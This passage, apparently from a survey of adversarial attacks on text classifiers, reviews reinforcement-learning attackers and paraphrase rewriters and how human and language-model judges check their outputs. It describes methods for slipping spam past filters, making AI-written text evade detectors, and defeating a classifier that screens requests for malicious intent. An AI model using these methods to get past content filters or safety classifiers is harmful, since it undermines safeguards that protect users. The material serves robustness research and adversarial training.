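*LexicalAT* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) trains an attacker only as a way to improve classifiers. The attacker is a generator that reads a training sentence and gives each word one of five instructions: keep it, or replace it with a synonym, a broader term, a narrower term or a "neighbour". Neighbours share a broader term in WordNet, as "fox" and "wolf" do. The replacement word comes from WordNet. The reward is the increase in the classifier's loss on the true label, with the average reward for that sentence as the baseline.

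After each update of the generator, the classifier trains on the altered sentence with the original label, and then on the original sentence. The generator and classifier continue to improve against each other. On SST-2, the accuracy of a convolutional network rose from 80.62% to 81.58% on ordinary test sentences, and from 68.04% to 76.28% on test sentences altered by a generator trained against that type of network. BERT gained less on ordinary sentences, rising from 92.60% to 93.03%.

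The method assumes that the original label is still right after a replacement, which is riskier for neighbours than for synonyms. Xu and colleagues suggest dropping any type of replacement that often changes labels in a given task. They also admit that some of the generated phrases are poor. "The most disappointing" Woody Allen film became "the most fail". A reader can tell that this is a complaint, so the label is correct, but it's not clear what a classifier gains from learning the phrase.

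### What carries over to the next sentence

A search that starts afresh has to rediscover the same weakness in every text. If a classifier reads "formidable" as negative, a trained policy can try that word first whenever it meets "superb". The experiments by Fang and colleagues show that such knowledge does carry over, mostly between similar texts. Their table gives the success rate on film-review sentences for policies trained on different collections:

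| Training texts | Success on film-review sentences |
|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 66.5% |
| Long film reviews | 51.4% |
| Restaurant and business reviews | 40.5% |
| News stories | 29.9% |
| None | 27.8% |

(The 66.5% is well below the 85.6% in their main results for the same collection, and they don't explain why.) A policy trained on news was hardly better than an untrained one. What the policy learns also seems to depend on the classifier, though the evidence is weak. When Xu and colleagues trained a recurrent network with examples from a generator trained on a convolutional network, its accuracy was 81.22%, compared with 81.44% when the generator had been trained on the recurrent network itself, a difference of four of the 1,821 test sentences.

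Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, measured the benefit of experience directly, though on images rather than text. With practice, their learner's success rate rose by up to 13.2% and its queries per successful attack fell by up to 16.9%. It did about as well on images it hadn't seen. The gains are useful, but the practice itself takes queries. Domico and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread these out to avoid detection or practise on a surrogate model.

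*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which uses language models to rewrite claims so that misinformation detectors miss them, avoids reinforcement learning partly because of the queries that training requires. Commercial services charge for queries and limit their rate. On SNLI, training saved *RL-ATTACK* five queries per attack. The collection has about 570,000 training pairs, so if training took one query for each, an attacker would have to attack 114,000 texts to make up for them. On the matched MNLI pairs, the trained attacker succeeded more often than the untrained one but used one more query per attack, so it would never make up for the training queries. None of this matters if the attacker can run the target, or a good surrogate, on their own machine.

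An attacker can also reuse information from earlier queries without training a policy. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stores this information and uses statistical tests to determine when a new query is unnecessary.

The case for a trained policy is strongest in adversarial training, where developers repeatedly need a new altered version of every training sentence as the classifier changes. Zang and colleagues needed 84 queries per sentence against ALBERT. At that rate, altering each of SST-2's 6,920 training sentences once would take about 580,000 runs of the classifier. The generator that Xu and colleagues trained makes one attempt per sentence, and calculating its reward takes two runs, for a total of about 14,000, plus any extra samples for the average reward. But a single attempt often fails, whereas a search would keep trying other words. On the test sentences, the generator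 lowered the convolutional network's accuracy only from 80.62% to 68.04%.

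## Training a model to rewrite the whole sentence

The attacks described so far keep most of the original sentence and edit individual words. A text generator can instead write the whole altered sentence, without a separate step to choose which words to change. For example, it could turn "A slow film with a superb cast" into "The cast is formidable, though the film drags".

Such a generator is usually an encoder-decoder. The encoder network reads the original sentence, and the decoder network writes a new one token by token, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability at each step. Each token it writes is an action, and a policy-gradient step adjusts the probabilities of all the written tokens according to a single reward for the finished sentence.

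The freedom to rewrite the whole sentence makes learning much harder. For a 30-token text, a model that can only keep or remove each token has about a billion possible outputs, while a model that generates 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,628 has about 10¹¹⁰, nearly all of them nonsense.

### DANCin SEQ2SEQ: rewriting spam

Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, trained a generator of this size to rewrite spam emails so that a filter would let them through. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word and ignores word order. It classified 96.0% of ordinary messages correctly. The generator started as a network that had learned to reproduce emails, and its reward for turning message x into x′ was

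λ · P(not spam | x′) + (1 − λ) · similarity(x, x′)

The first term is the filter's probability for the wrong label. The second compares numerical summaries of the two messages. A separate network, which Wong calls the "impartial judge", produces these summaries. Wong tried values of λ from 0.5 to 0.95.

The generator learned which words the filter associated with spam. It removed "prize" from one message and "best" from another, and sometimes found a reasonable substitute. But in the main experiment, none of the examples Wong presents as promising reached the 0.5 probability of "not spam" needed to change the prediction. In one, that probability rose from 0.00008 to 0.002, while part of the message became "we have have your version of programs".

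The next table suggests why progress stalled. The first two probabilities come from this example, and the other probability and the similarities are invented.

| Output | P(not spam) | Similarity | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Reward, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.00008 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Faithful edit | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.476 | 0.049 |
| String of Enron business words | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.946 |

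The faithful edit makes "not spam" 25 times more likely but gets a lower reward than a copy, because the raw probability has hardly moved. By contrast, Melbourne's flipped-label loss would have fallen by 3.2. Nonsense gets the highest reward at both settings, and the generator learned to produce it. Most of the non-spam training messages came from the energy company Enron, and some of the generator's later outputs were just strings of words from those messages, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda".

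Wong then trained on the 171 spam messages the filter was least certain about. Rewriting one of them raised the probability of "not spam" from 0.008 to 0.984, but the new text included "am kind of of president - president president ceo".

In every experiment, the generator's text became repetitive and nearly meaningless within one to four passes through the data. Wong writes that this made a more thorough evaluation infeasible, so he reports no success rate and no check by human readers. The experiments show that a generator can learn from a classifier's probabilities which words to avoid, but not that it can reliably fool the classifier while keeping the message's meaning.

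### Starting from paraphrases and misspellings

A generator that can already paraphrase has much less to learn. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) first trains its generator on 5 million pairs of sentences with similar meanings, with misspellings added to at most 10% of the words. The generator might learn, for example, to turn "movie was good" into "film is gud". Its decoder has one part that writes words and another that spells them out letter by letter, since no fixed vocabulary could contain every misspelling. Another part of the network learns to imitate the target's predictions, which helps the decoder identify which words matter.

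This pretraining produces plausible variations but gives the generator no reason to prefer ones that fool the target. The reinforcement stage does that with the reward

1 · (1 − P(true label)) + 0.5 · semantic similarity + 0.25 · lexical similarity

A trained network estimates how close the two texts are in meaning, and another estimates how few letters have changed.

For each text, the generator produces two outputs. It draws one at random from its probabilities and writes the other "greedily", taking the most probable token at every step. Suppose the greedy output for the running example is "A slow movie with a superb cast" and the sampled one is "A slow film with a formidable cast". With invented scores between 0 and 1, their rewards are

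greedy: 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.81

sampled: 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.35

The sampled output beats the greedy one by 0.54, so training makes it more likely. If it had scored lower, training would have made it less likely. The greedy reward is a useful baseline because it measures what the generator can currently do without exploring. (The formula in the paper adjusts the probability of the greedy output instead, which contradicts the paper's description and is probably a misprint.)

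Vijayaraghavan and Roy attacked a word-based convolutional network on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, and a letter-based one on news stories sorted into four topics. They report the fall in accuracy as a share of the starting accuracy, which was 89.95% on IMDB and 89.11% on news. The table gives these falls, with the remaining accuracy in brackets.

| Attack | IMDB | News |
|---|---|---|
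| Random edits | 2.46% (87.7%) | 9.64% (80.5%) |
| Translation into German and back | 25.38% (67.1%) | 22.45% (69.1%) |
| Generator without reinforcement | 38.05% (55.7%) | 33.58% (59.2%) |
| DeepWordBug | 68.73% (28.1%) | 65.80% (30.5%) |
| Generator with reinforcement | 79.43% (18.5%) | 72.16% (24.8%) |

DeepWordBug ranks words by importance and misspells the top ones. It did far better than the generator without reinforcement, so aiming at the target's weak points matters more than making a wide range of edits. The details of the network mattered less than the reinforcement stage. A version that wrote only letter by letter still reduced IMDB accuracy by 73.5%, and one without the signal for where to make changes reduced it by 71.45%.

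To check whether the meaning had changed, they took 100 random examples that had fooled the target and showed each to three workers. The workers' sentiment labels matched the original label 94.6% of the time. The workers also rated how similar each text was to its original, from 0 ("very different") to 3 ("very similar"), and the average was 1.916.

These results suggest that the texts changed noticeably but usually kept their sentiment. A long review often repeats its opinion, so its sentiment can stay clear after a few bad edits that would ruin a single sentence. But the workers also saw the original text, which may have helped them guess the intended label. The paper doesn't report how often workers agreed with the labels of unaltered reviews, or how many of the 100 examples a majority labelled differently.

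### A reward that fails every invalid sentence

Vijayaraghavan and Roy's reward is a sum, so a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another, and a generator can get a high reward by turning praise into criticism. Suppose it writes "A slow film with a dreadful cast", which lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.02, and the network that scores similarity of meaning gives it 0.85 because most of the words are the same. The reward is 0.98 + 0.425 + 0.2 = 1.605, which is higher than the reward for "formidable". Even if the semantic similarity were zero, the reward would be 1.18, compared with 0.85 for an exact copy.

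Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, tried to prevent this trade. They started from T5, a large pre-trained encoder-decoder that others had already trained to paraphrase, and used the reward

r = max(0, min(10, 35 · δ · V))

where V is the drop in the true label's probability. δ is 1 if the rewrite passes every one of the following tests, and 0 if it fails any:

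- A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another gives less than a 20% probability that the rewrite contradicts the original.
- The two sentence vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.
- A grammar classifier gives at least a 50% probability that the rewrite is acceptable English.
- The lengths differ by no more than 30 characters.
- The rewrite doesn't add a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end.

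"Dreadful" should fail the first test and earn nothing, even if it fools the classifier. "Formidable" would earn the maximum of 10 if it passed. A rewrite that only lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 would also earn 10, because a drop of 0.286 is enough. An attack that nearly works can therefore earn the same reward as one that works.

Training also subtracts a baseline, which is the average reward of 48 earlier rewrites of the same sentence, and a penalty for drifting away from the original paraphraser:

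0.4 · (log π(x′|x) − log ρ(x′|x)) / T

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives to the rewrite, ρ is the probability that the original paraphraser gives it, and T is the number of tokens. If the trained model makes each token ten times more likely on average than the original did, the penalty is only 0.92, so it matters mainly when the reward is already close to the baseline.

Roth and colleagues added the last two tests after seeing what the generator did without them. It had shortened a complaint about the film *Safe Conduct* to just the film's title, and had added "although" and "nonetheless" to the full sentence. It also tried inserting phone numbers, translating a word into French, asking "but why?", and writing that the film "fails to fail to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The team did not write separate rules against these other tricks.

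They tested the method on film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes and on short pieces of financial news labelled by their likely effect on a share price. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 48 rewrites fooled the target and passed all the tests. They varied how the model produced the rewrites and the "temperature" during training, which controls how random its outputs are. The table gives success rates in percent.

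| Texts and training | Random sampling | Beam search | Beam search, low diversity | Beam search, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, untrained | 30.6 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 24.5 |
| Film, 0.85 | 41.8 | 85.5 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| Film, 1.15 | 46.8 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 37.3 |
| Finance, untrained | 20.8 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 21.4 |
| Finance, 0.85 | 72.3 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 76.1 |
| Finance, 1.15 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 79.9 | 77.4 |

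("Untrained" means the original paraphraser, and the numbers in the first column are training temperatures. The paper's text gives lower best results for beam search, 61.9% and 82.0%, but its comparison with other attacks uses the figures in the table.)

Neither temperature was clearly better. Beam search, which looks for the most probable sentences, did worst before training and best after it, presumably because training made the successful tricks the model's most probable outputs. Results varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Each figure comes from whichever of three runs did best on separate validation data.

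Roth and colleagues didn't remove individual tests from the reward or compare their all-or-nothing rule with a weighted sum, so their experiments don't show how much the rule helps. *RL-ATTACK* compared several reward designs, including its three ways of scoring the drop in confidence, and found that none was consistently better than the others.

On the film reviews, the trained model succeeded 85.5% of the time with 48 queries per sentence. Under the same tests, TextFooler succeeded 67.7% of the time with 52 queries, and the strongest search succeeded 93.9% of the time with 976. But the model must first be trained, and each pass through the 2,972 training sentences takes up to about 146,000 queries, most of them to update the baselines. Running the strongest search on all 359 test sentences would take about 350,000 queries, so the trained model saves queries overall only if the attacker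 uses it on many more sentences.

Three of the researchers then judged rewrites of 41 pieces of financial news without knowing which method had produced them. In their judgment, only 59% of the trained model's successful rewrites and 50% of those from the strongest search kept the original label. All of the untrained paraphraser's successful rewrites kept it, but there were far fewer of them.

The tests are automated, and a generator can learn to pass them without keeping the label. Given a sentence saying that a company "will reduce a maximum of ten jobs", the trained model wrote that the company "will benefit from reducing ten jobs". The rewrite doesn't necessarily contradict the original, but it turns bad news into good news. The model also rewrote a complaint about a film's "unlikable characters" in several nearly identical ways that ended with "but there is something". That phrase has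 much the same effect as "nonetheless", which the rules forbid. Roth and colleagues noticed that the model had learned phrases that change the prediction for many different sentences and was inserting them everywhere.

### Rewriting to improve a classifier

Kassem and Saad wanted better classifiers rather than a stronger attack. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, introduced TPRL ("targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning"), which starts from FLAN-T5, a version of T5. They first trained it on 76,857 paraphrase pairs, having removed pairs that shared too many words or kept too much of the word order. The reward in the reinforcement stage is

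0.5 · (1 − P(true label)) + 0.5 · mutual implication

Mutual implication averages the probability that the rewrite follows from the original and the probability that the original follows from the rewrite. It is much stricter than ordinary similarity scores, which Kassem and Saad found could be high even for the pair "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop".

This reward is also a sum, but changing the meaning lowers it more. If "dreadful" has a mutual implication of 0.01, its reward is 0.49 + 0.005 = 0.495, which is less than the 0.55 for an exact copy. If "formidable" has a mutual implication of 0.8, its reward is 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.75.

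After training the generator, they rewrote the classifier's training sentences, discarded rewrites with a mutual implication below 0.5, and added the rest to the training data with their original labels. They then trained a new classifier from scratch. Few rewrites survived this filter on some datasets. For SST-2, the average was only 359, compared with 6,920 original sentences. The results for SST-2, and for rewritten test sentences averaged over the datasets, were:

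| Classifier | SST-2 before | SST-2 after | Rewrites before | Rewrites after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 90.88% | 91.15% | 34.84% | 42.28% |
| BERT, large | 91.43% | 92.58% | 41.51% | 44.36% |
| RoBERTa, base | 94.34% | 94.00% | 37.27% | 43.41% |
| RoBERTa, large | 93.73% | 94.72% | 40.27% | 49.22% |
| DeBERTa, large | 94.89% | 95.82% | 34.66% | 47.82% |

Across five datasets, accuracy on ordinary test sentences rose in 19 of 23 comparisons and fell in four, though an appendix lists one of those four as no change. The biggest rise was 2.8 percentage points, for DeBERTa on hate speech, but most were below 1 point. Since Kassem and Saad used the same random seed before and after, and report no repeated runs, some of these differences may be due to chance.

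Reinforcement also added little to ordinary paraphrasing. On the two datasets where the filter kept enough rewrites from the paraphraser without reinforcement, TPRL gave higher accuracy in seven of nine comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 points. On the other datasets, TPRL had the advantage of producing enough usable rewrites. One of its generators, which attacked BERT-base with hate speech, earned only low rewards and failed to learn.

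Rewrites aimed at one classifier often helped others. For example, those aimed at BERT-large raised DeBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 to 96.15%, more than rewrites aimed at DeBERTa itself did.

Human readers accepted 72% of TPRL's rewrites in a sample of 36, compared with 51.5% and 32.2% for two earlier paraphrase attacks. According to the paper, the readers judged whether the sentiment matched, but the instructions in its appendix ask whether the two sentences have at least partly the same meaning. Either way, they rejected about ten of the 36. If the rewrites in the training data are similar, some of them teach the classifier a wrong label. Some of the classifier's answers that were counted as errors on rewritten test sentences may also be correct.

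### Newer rewriters

Researchers have since used the approach on other kinds of classifier. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained a language model to paraphrase AI-written text so that detectors would classify it as human-written, and the paraphrases also evaded two detectors not used in training. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) trained a rewriter against a classifier that screens requests for malicious intent. The training raised the rewriter's success rate by about 6% compared with prompting alone.

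Large language models can already paraphrase well, so an attacker can prompt one instead of training a generator. The attack by Sultana and colleagues rewrites whole texts this way, using the target's output to guide the next attempt. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models both paraphrase statements to fool a lie-detection classifier. They get up to ten attempts, with feedback on the classifier's confidence after each one.

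### When a rewrite hides the cause of an error

Rewriting whole sentences can test whether a classifier handles different ways of saying the same thing. Replacing individual words can't test how the classifier responds when the praise comes before the criticism, or when one clause is split into two. Like the trained policies described earlier, a trained rewriter is also useful when developers need many altered sentences.

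Rewriting the whole sentence is much less useful for finding out why a classifier made a mistake. Suppose the classifier labels "A slow film with a superb cast" positive and "The cast is formidable, though the film drags" negative. The cause could be "formidable", "drags", "though", or the criticism's new position at the end. If the rewrite had only changed "superb" to "formidable", the new word would be the most likely cause.

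One of TPRL's examples has the same problem. The original review says that *The Bourne Identity* proves "a fresh take is always possible". The rewrite calls the film "the identity of bourne" and says it proves "you dont need to reinvent the wheel". A classifier might fail to recognise the title or misinterpret the idiom, but it might also respond to a real change in meaning, because the new sentence seems to be a defence of old ideas rather than praise for a fresh one.

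A tester can narrow down which change caused the error by putting the original phrases back one at a time and rerunning the classifier. If restoring one phrase corrects the prediction, the last two versions form a minimal pair. This doesn't always work, because a change in word order may affect the whole sentence, and some intermediate versions may be ungrammatical.

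## Checking grammar and labels by hand

Someone still has to check whether an altered sentence is an adversarial example, whichever program wrote it. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, point out that a good adversarial image only has to fool the classifier and look like the original, whereas a text also has to read naturally and keep its true label. Changing one word can make a text fail either of these extra requirements. If an attack replaces "expensive" with "cheap", an example from *Breaking BERT* (2025), and both the reader and the classifier change their answers, the classifier is right. If the new text is gibberish, it has no right answer, so a "wrong" one reveals little about the classifier. An automatic count would record an error in both cases.

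### What the Melbourne team removed and repaired

After the substitution step, Li and colleagues filtered the pairs by loss, removed garbled sentences and sentences with wrong or ambiguous labels, and repaired small errors.

The loss filter needs no human judgement. The team discarded every pair with a loss difference below 1, a threshold they chose by experiment. Such a pair might fool the surrogate, but only with low confidence, so they didn't expect it to fool the other teams' classifiers.

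How strict this filter is depends on the label, which the paper again doesn't specify. On the flipped label, a difference of 1 means that the label's probability has grown by a factor of 2.72. If the surrogate starts at 0.9 for "positive", the flipped label only has to rise from 0.1 to 0.27, so a pair can pass while the surrogate still predicts "positive". A sentence that starts at 0.6 can never pass, because its flipped-label loss is only 0.916 to begin with. On the true label, a difference of 1 divides the probability by 2.72. That leaves at most 0.37, so every pair that passes has changed the prediction. The "thrill" pair fits the flipped label better, since the team submitted it although the surrogate classified both sentences as positive. (A repair after the filter could also explain this.)

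The filter also works poorly for antonyms. A successful antonym changes the true label but not the prediction. If the program measured both sentences' losses on the same label, the losses for the best antonym pairs would be nearly equal, and the filter would discard them. These pairs would pass if the program measured each sentence's loss on its own true label.

People removed garbled sentences and sentences with doubtful labels, such as "I don't like this lovely movie". Li and colleagues write that they found it hard to stop the program from generating sentences with doubtful labels. The paper gives no example of a garbled sentence.

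The repairs were small, such as adding or removing "a" or "the", but they can still affect a network that processes runs of three, four and five tokens. Inserting "the" into the middle of a long sentence breaks up nine of those runs and creates 12 new ones. The paper doesn't mention running the repaired sentences through the surrogate again.

Only 42 of the 521 original sentences made it through these steps. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to low confidence and poor sentences, but don't report how many pairs each step removed. Those counts would help anyone trying to improve the method. If most pairs failed the loss filter, the attack was too weak, and a better search might help. If most failed the manual checks, the program was often fooling the surrogate with bad sentences, and a better search would probably produce more of them. Li and colleagues wrote that they couldn't really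 call the automatic approach a success.

### Labels that the breakers chose themselves

In the contest, only the breakers' own labels counted, but the organisers also provided crowd-sourced labels so that teams could look for large deviations. Ettinger and colleagues reviewed the breakers' labels and found some of them "questionable".

They don't list the doubtful ones, but a pair they print from Ohio State shows how much can depend on a label. The original calls a film a "bizarre (and sometimes repulsive) exercise" that is "a little too willing" to swoon in its own weird embrace. The altered version changes this to "just willing enough", and the team labelled it positive. All six classifiers predicted "negative" for both sentences, so the pair broke all six. But many readers would probably think that a sometimes repulsive exercise is still a bad film, in which case none of the classifiers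 made a mistake.

For future contests, Ettinger and colleagues proposed an extra phase in which outsiders, such as crowd workers, check the labels. To save time and money, the outsiders could check only the sentences that a builder or another breaker contests. This would miss some errors, because builders have no reason to contest a wrong label that matches their system's prediction. The organisers also wanted outsiders to review whether each pair was minimal, since some breakers had changed their sentences a lot.

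### How to set up the check

The judges should be people who did not build the attack and do not know the original sentence or the intended label. Suppose a program changes "The plot is a total mess" to "The plot is a lovely mess". Anyone who has seen the original will probably read the new version as a complaint, but someone who hasn't may not.

The survey by Xu and colleagues is a good model for the questions. They asked crowd workers whether the altered text was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it was, and whether its sentiment was positive or negative, with "cannot tell" as a third option. Workers saw the original only for the paraphrase question. It is safest to ask that question last, or to ask different people, so that the original can't influence the other answers.

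Grammar, label and meaning need separate questions because an edit can damage any one of them alone. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, an attack on a news classifier changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday". The story's topic stayed the same and the grammar was still correct, but the day was wrong. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the meaning of sentences and had two people judge 200 of the results. Both found a different meaning in at least 98% of them, but worse fluency in only 34% to 45%.

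Crowd workers sometimes click without reading, so Xu and colleagues answered 10% of the questions themselves beforehand. Workers had to get eight out of ten of these right to start, and after that every page of ten questions included another pre-answered question. Anyone whose accuracy fell below 80% had to stop.

Annotators should also judge unaltered sentences, because people disagree even about ordinary reviews. When Xu and colleagues showed workers 50 originals, 86% of the answers matched the known sentiment, 6% were the opposite and 7% were "cannot tell". The workers rated the text natural only 72% of the time. Without this baseline, an attack whose texts kept their label in 80% of answers would seem to have damaged 20% of its texts.

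Researchers have to fix the rule for split votes in advance. One option is to use five judges and keep a sentence only if at least four choose the claimed label. If each judge independently gives a good sentence the right label 86% of the time, this rule discards about 15% of good sentences, whereas a simple majority discards about 2%. But a simple majority also keeps sentences that two out of five readers misunderstood, and those are poor evidence against a classifier.

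The raw share of matching answers can make agreement look better than it is. If two judges each call 90% of sentences positive, they will agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses to compare language models with human judges, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two judges in the example would reach only 0.44 if they agreed on 90% of the sentences. For comparison, the human average in *Judge's Verdict* is 0.801.

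The checker should record every repair and run the repaired text through the model again. If a repair changes more than an article or a word ending, the sentence should also go back to the judges.

### A batch of seven sentences

Suppose a program has altered seven sentences, and the surrogate classified all the originals correctly and all the altered versions wrongly according to the original labels. The sentences, probabilities and votes are invented.

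| Altered sentence | Replaced word | Original label | Probability of that label | Fall in flipped-label loss | Votes: positive / negative / cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slow film with a formidable cast | superb | positive | 0.90 → 0.30 | 1.95 | 4 / 0 / 1 |
| A ingenious script saves the second half | witty | positive | 0.92 → 0.35 | 2.09 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| The plot is a lovely mess | total | negative | 0.92 → 0.25 | 2.24 | 2 / 2 / 1 |
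| The jokes land considerably | well | positive | 0.88 → 0.40 | 1.61 | 3 / 0 / 2 |
| A laughable film about family life | funny | positive | 0.93 → 0.20 | 2.44 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
| A warm drama about two nuns | sisters | positive | 0.91 → 0.38 | 1.93 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| The ending functions | works | positive | 0.60 → 0.45 | 0.32 | – |

"The ending functions" fails the Melbourne filter, so no one has to read it. Five judges read the other six in random order, mixed with four unaltered sentences from other reviews. All five judges label two of the unaltered sentences correctly. Each of the other two gets four correct votes, and the two remaining votes are a "cannot tell" and a "positive" for a negative sentence. The judges are therefore mostly reliable, with 18 correct answers out of 20. For the altered sentences, only 20 of the 30 answers match the original label.

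To measure agreement among five judges, the checker can count pairs of judges. Each sentence has ten pairs, and over the ten sentences 70 of the 100 pairs agree, so Pₒ is 0.70. Of the 50 answers, 60% are "positive", 30% "negative" and 10% "cannot tell". Two answers drawn at random would match with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, which gives

κ = (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.44

This is low, but the figure is 0.63 for the unaltered sentences and only 0.26 for the altered ones. The program has made the sentences harder to label, which a single figure for the whole batch would not show.

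The four-out-of-five rule excludes "lovely mess" and "land considerably". Four judges also rated "land considerably" very unnatural. "Laughable" gets four votes, but for the wrong label. Readers think the sentence is negative, and the surrogate also classifies it as negative, so the surrogate made no error.

The checker corrects "A ingenious script" to "An ingenious script". This raises the surrogate's probability for "positive" back to 0.58, so its prediction is right again and the attack fails. The fall in loss is still 1.66, so the Melbourne filter alone would have let the pair through.

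Five new judges then compare the two remaining sentences with their originals. Four of them accept "formidable" as a paraphrase of "superb", but none accepts "nuns" for "sisters". The sentence about the nuns is still an adversarial example, because it is clearly positive and the surrogate classified it as negative, but it isn't evidence that the surrogate fails on paraphrases. The batch therefore yields two adversarial examples, one of them a paraphrase, whereas the program alone would have reported seven.

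### What grammar checkers and similarity scores miss

Asking five judges the label question about each of 521 sentences would require 2,605 answers, which makes software an appealing alternative.

Grammar checkers are cheap and catch mistakes like "a ingenious", but many bad substitutions are grammatical. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, compared five attacks on film-review sentences. According to the checker LanguageTool, the attacks increased grammatical errors by only 1.5% to 3.0%. Yet GPT-4o rated just 28% to 38% of the altered sentences as fully understandable. (There is no such figure for the originals, so some of them may have failed as well.)

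A neural network trained to recognise acceptable sentences isn't necessarily better. Xu and colleagues tried a version of BERT, and it rated word salad from one of the attacks as very acceptable. They had more success with the probability that the language model XLNet gives to the sentence s, adjusted for its length in tokens, |s|:

acceptability = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

The difference in score between the original and altered texts agreed well with people's ratings of three attacks. The match is looser for single sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes experiments in which BERT and XLNet predicted how acceptable people would find a sentence. The correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.70 to 0.74, so the predictions explained about half of the variation in the ratings. Sentence probability also penalises rare words, even when they are correct.

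A worse problem with similarity scores is that they depend heavily on how many words have stayed the same, as Chiang and Lee's tests showed. "A slow film with a dreadful cast" and the original have seven different words between them and share five, while "The cast is formidable, though the film drags" and the original have 11 and share two. A score based on shared words would rate the sentence that reverses the opinion higher.

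Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same pattern in software meant to detect when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning. The software flagged a rewrite if its similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 edits that changed the meaning, the lowest of which scored 0.832. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608. A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped much, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993. The test was small, and its single author was also the only annotator. Some other similarity models did much better when both kinds of edit changed about the same number of words.

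*Sentence Smith* is a broader test, with 29 similarity models. It gave each model a sentence, a real paraphrase, and a similarly worded version with a different meaning. The models scored the altered version at least as high as the paraphrase 31% of the time when the change was an antonym, 29% when it was a negation, and 21% when two participants swapped roles ("the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger"). An attacker who uses such a score as the only check on meaning would therefore accept many edits that change the meaning.

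### Language models as judges

Large language models can answer the same questions as people. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, used one to decide whether an altered question still meant the same as the original, which required each to follow from the other. Some of their attacks try thousands of candidates, and checking each one this way would have taken too much computation. Those attacks instead searched with a similarity score that needs less computation, and used the language model only to check the finished texts.

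In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B judged the grammar and sense of 100 generated texts and agreed with the human verdict 80.9% of the time. It agreed with GPT-5.4 only 73.4% of the time, so a different judge could noticeably change the results.

Guo and colleagues tested whether altered film reviews kept their original labels. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered sentences correctly, but only 60.6% to 66.2% of the altered ones, depending on the attack. Ten volunteers labelled 62.8% to 70.4% of altered sentences correctly. The volunteers and GPT-4o saw texts from attacks with different query limits, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the attacks that ranked first and last were the same in both tests.

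Similar averages don't show that a model can tell good sentences from bad ones, though. Two judges could each confirm the labels of 66% of the sentences and still disagree about as many as 68% of them. A language model that judges sentiment is also a classifier, so an adversarial example may fool it. If it disagrees with the original label, either the sentence's sentiment has changed or the attack has fooled the judge too. The risk of fooling the judge is greatest when the judge and the target are the same model or closely related models.

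Using several models doesn't solve this. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 language-model judges with people on texts in eight languages of India. On subjective questions, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of the agreement between people. Most of this gap disappeared on the one question with a verifiable answer. Combining models moved the result closer to the models' shared opinion, not to the human one. The sentiment of "The plot is a lovely mess" is also a subjective question.

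The safest use for a language model is therefore to discard obvious failures before people read the rest. If it wrongly rejects a good sentence, the attacker only loses an example, and human judges can still catch any bad sentence it accepts. For a set as small as Melbourne's 42 pairs, people can check everything that is left. Developers who need thousands of sentences for adversarial training can't do that, but they can have people check the labels on a random sample of the accepted sentences and report how many were wrong.

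## What human judges found in generated examples

Researchers who publish an attack often have very few people check its output. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) reviewed 15 papers on attacks and found that eight used between two and six judges, and three used none. Jin and colleagues used two for TextFooler. When other researchers showed the output of such attacks to larger groups, it generally looked much worse.

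### Does the label survive?

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers trained on film and business reviews, kept texts of up to 50 words, and recruited 378 participants. Each participant read five altered texts and five unaltered ones, one at a time, without seeing two versions of the same text. They identified each text's sentiment, judged its grammar and clarity, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts, first alone and then next to the originals.

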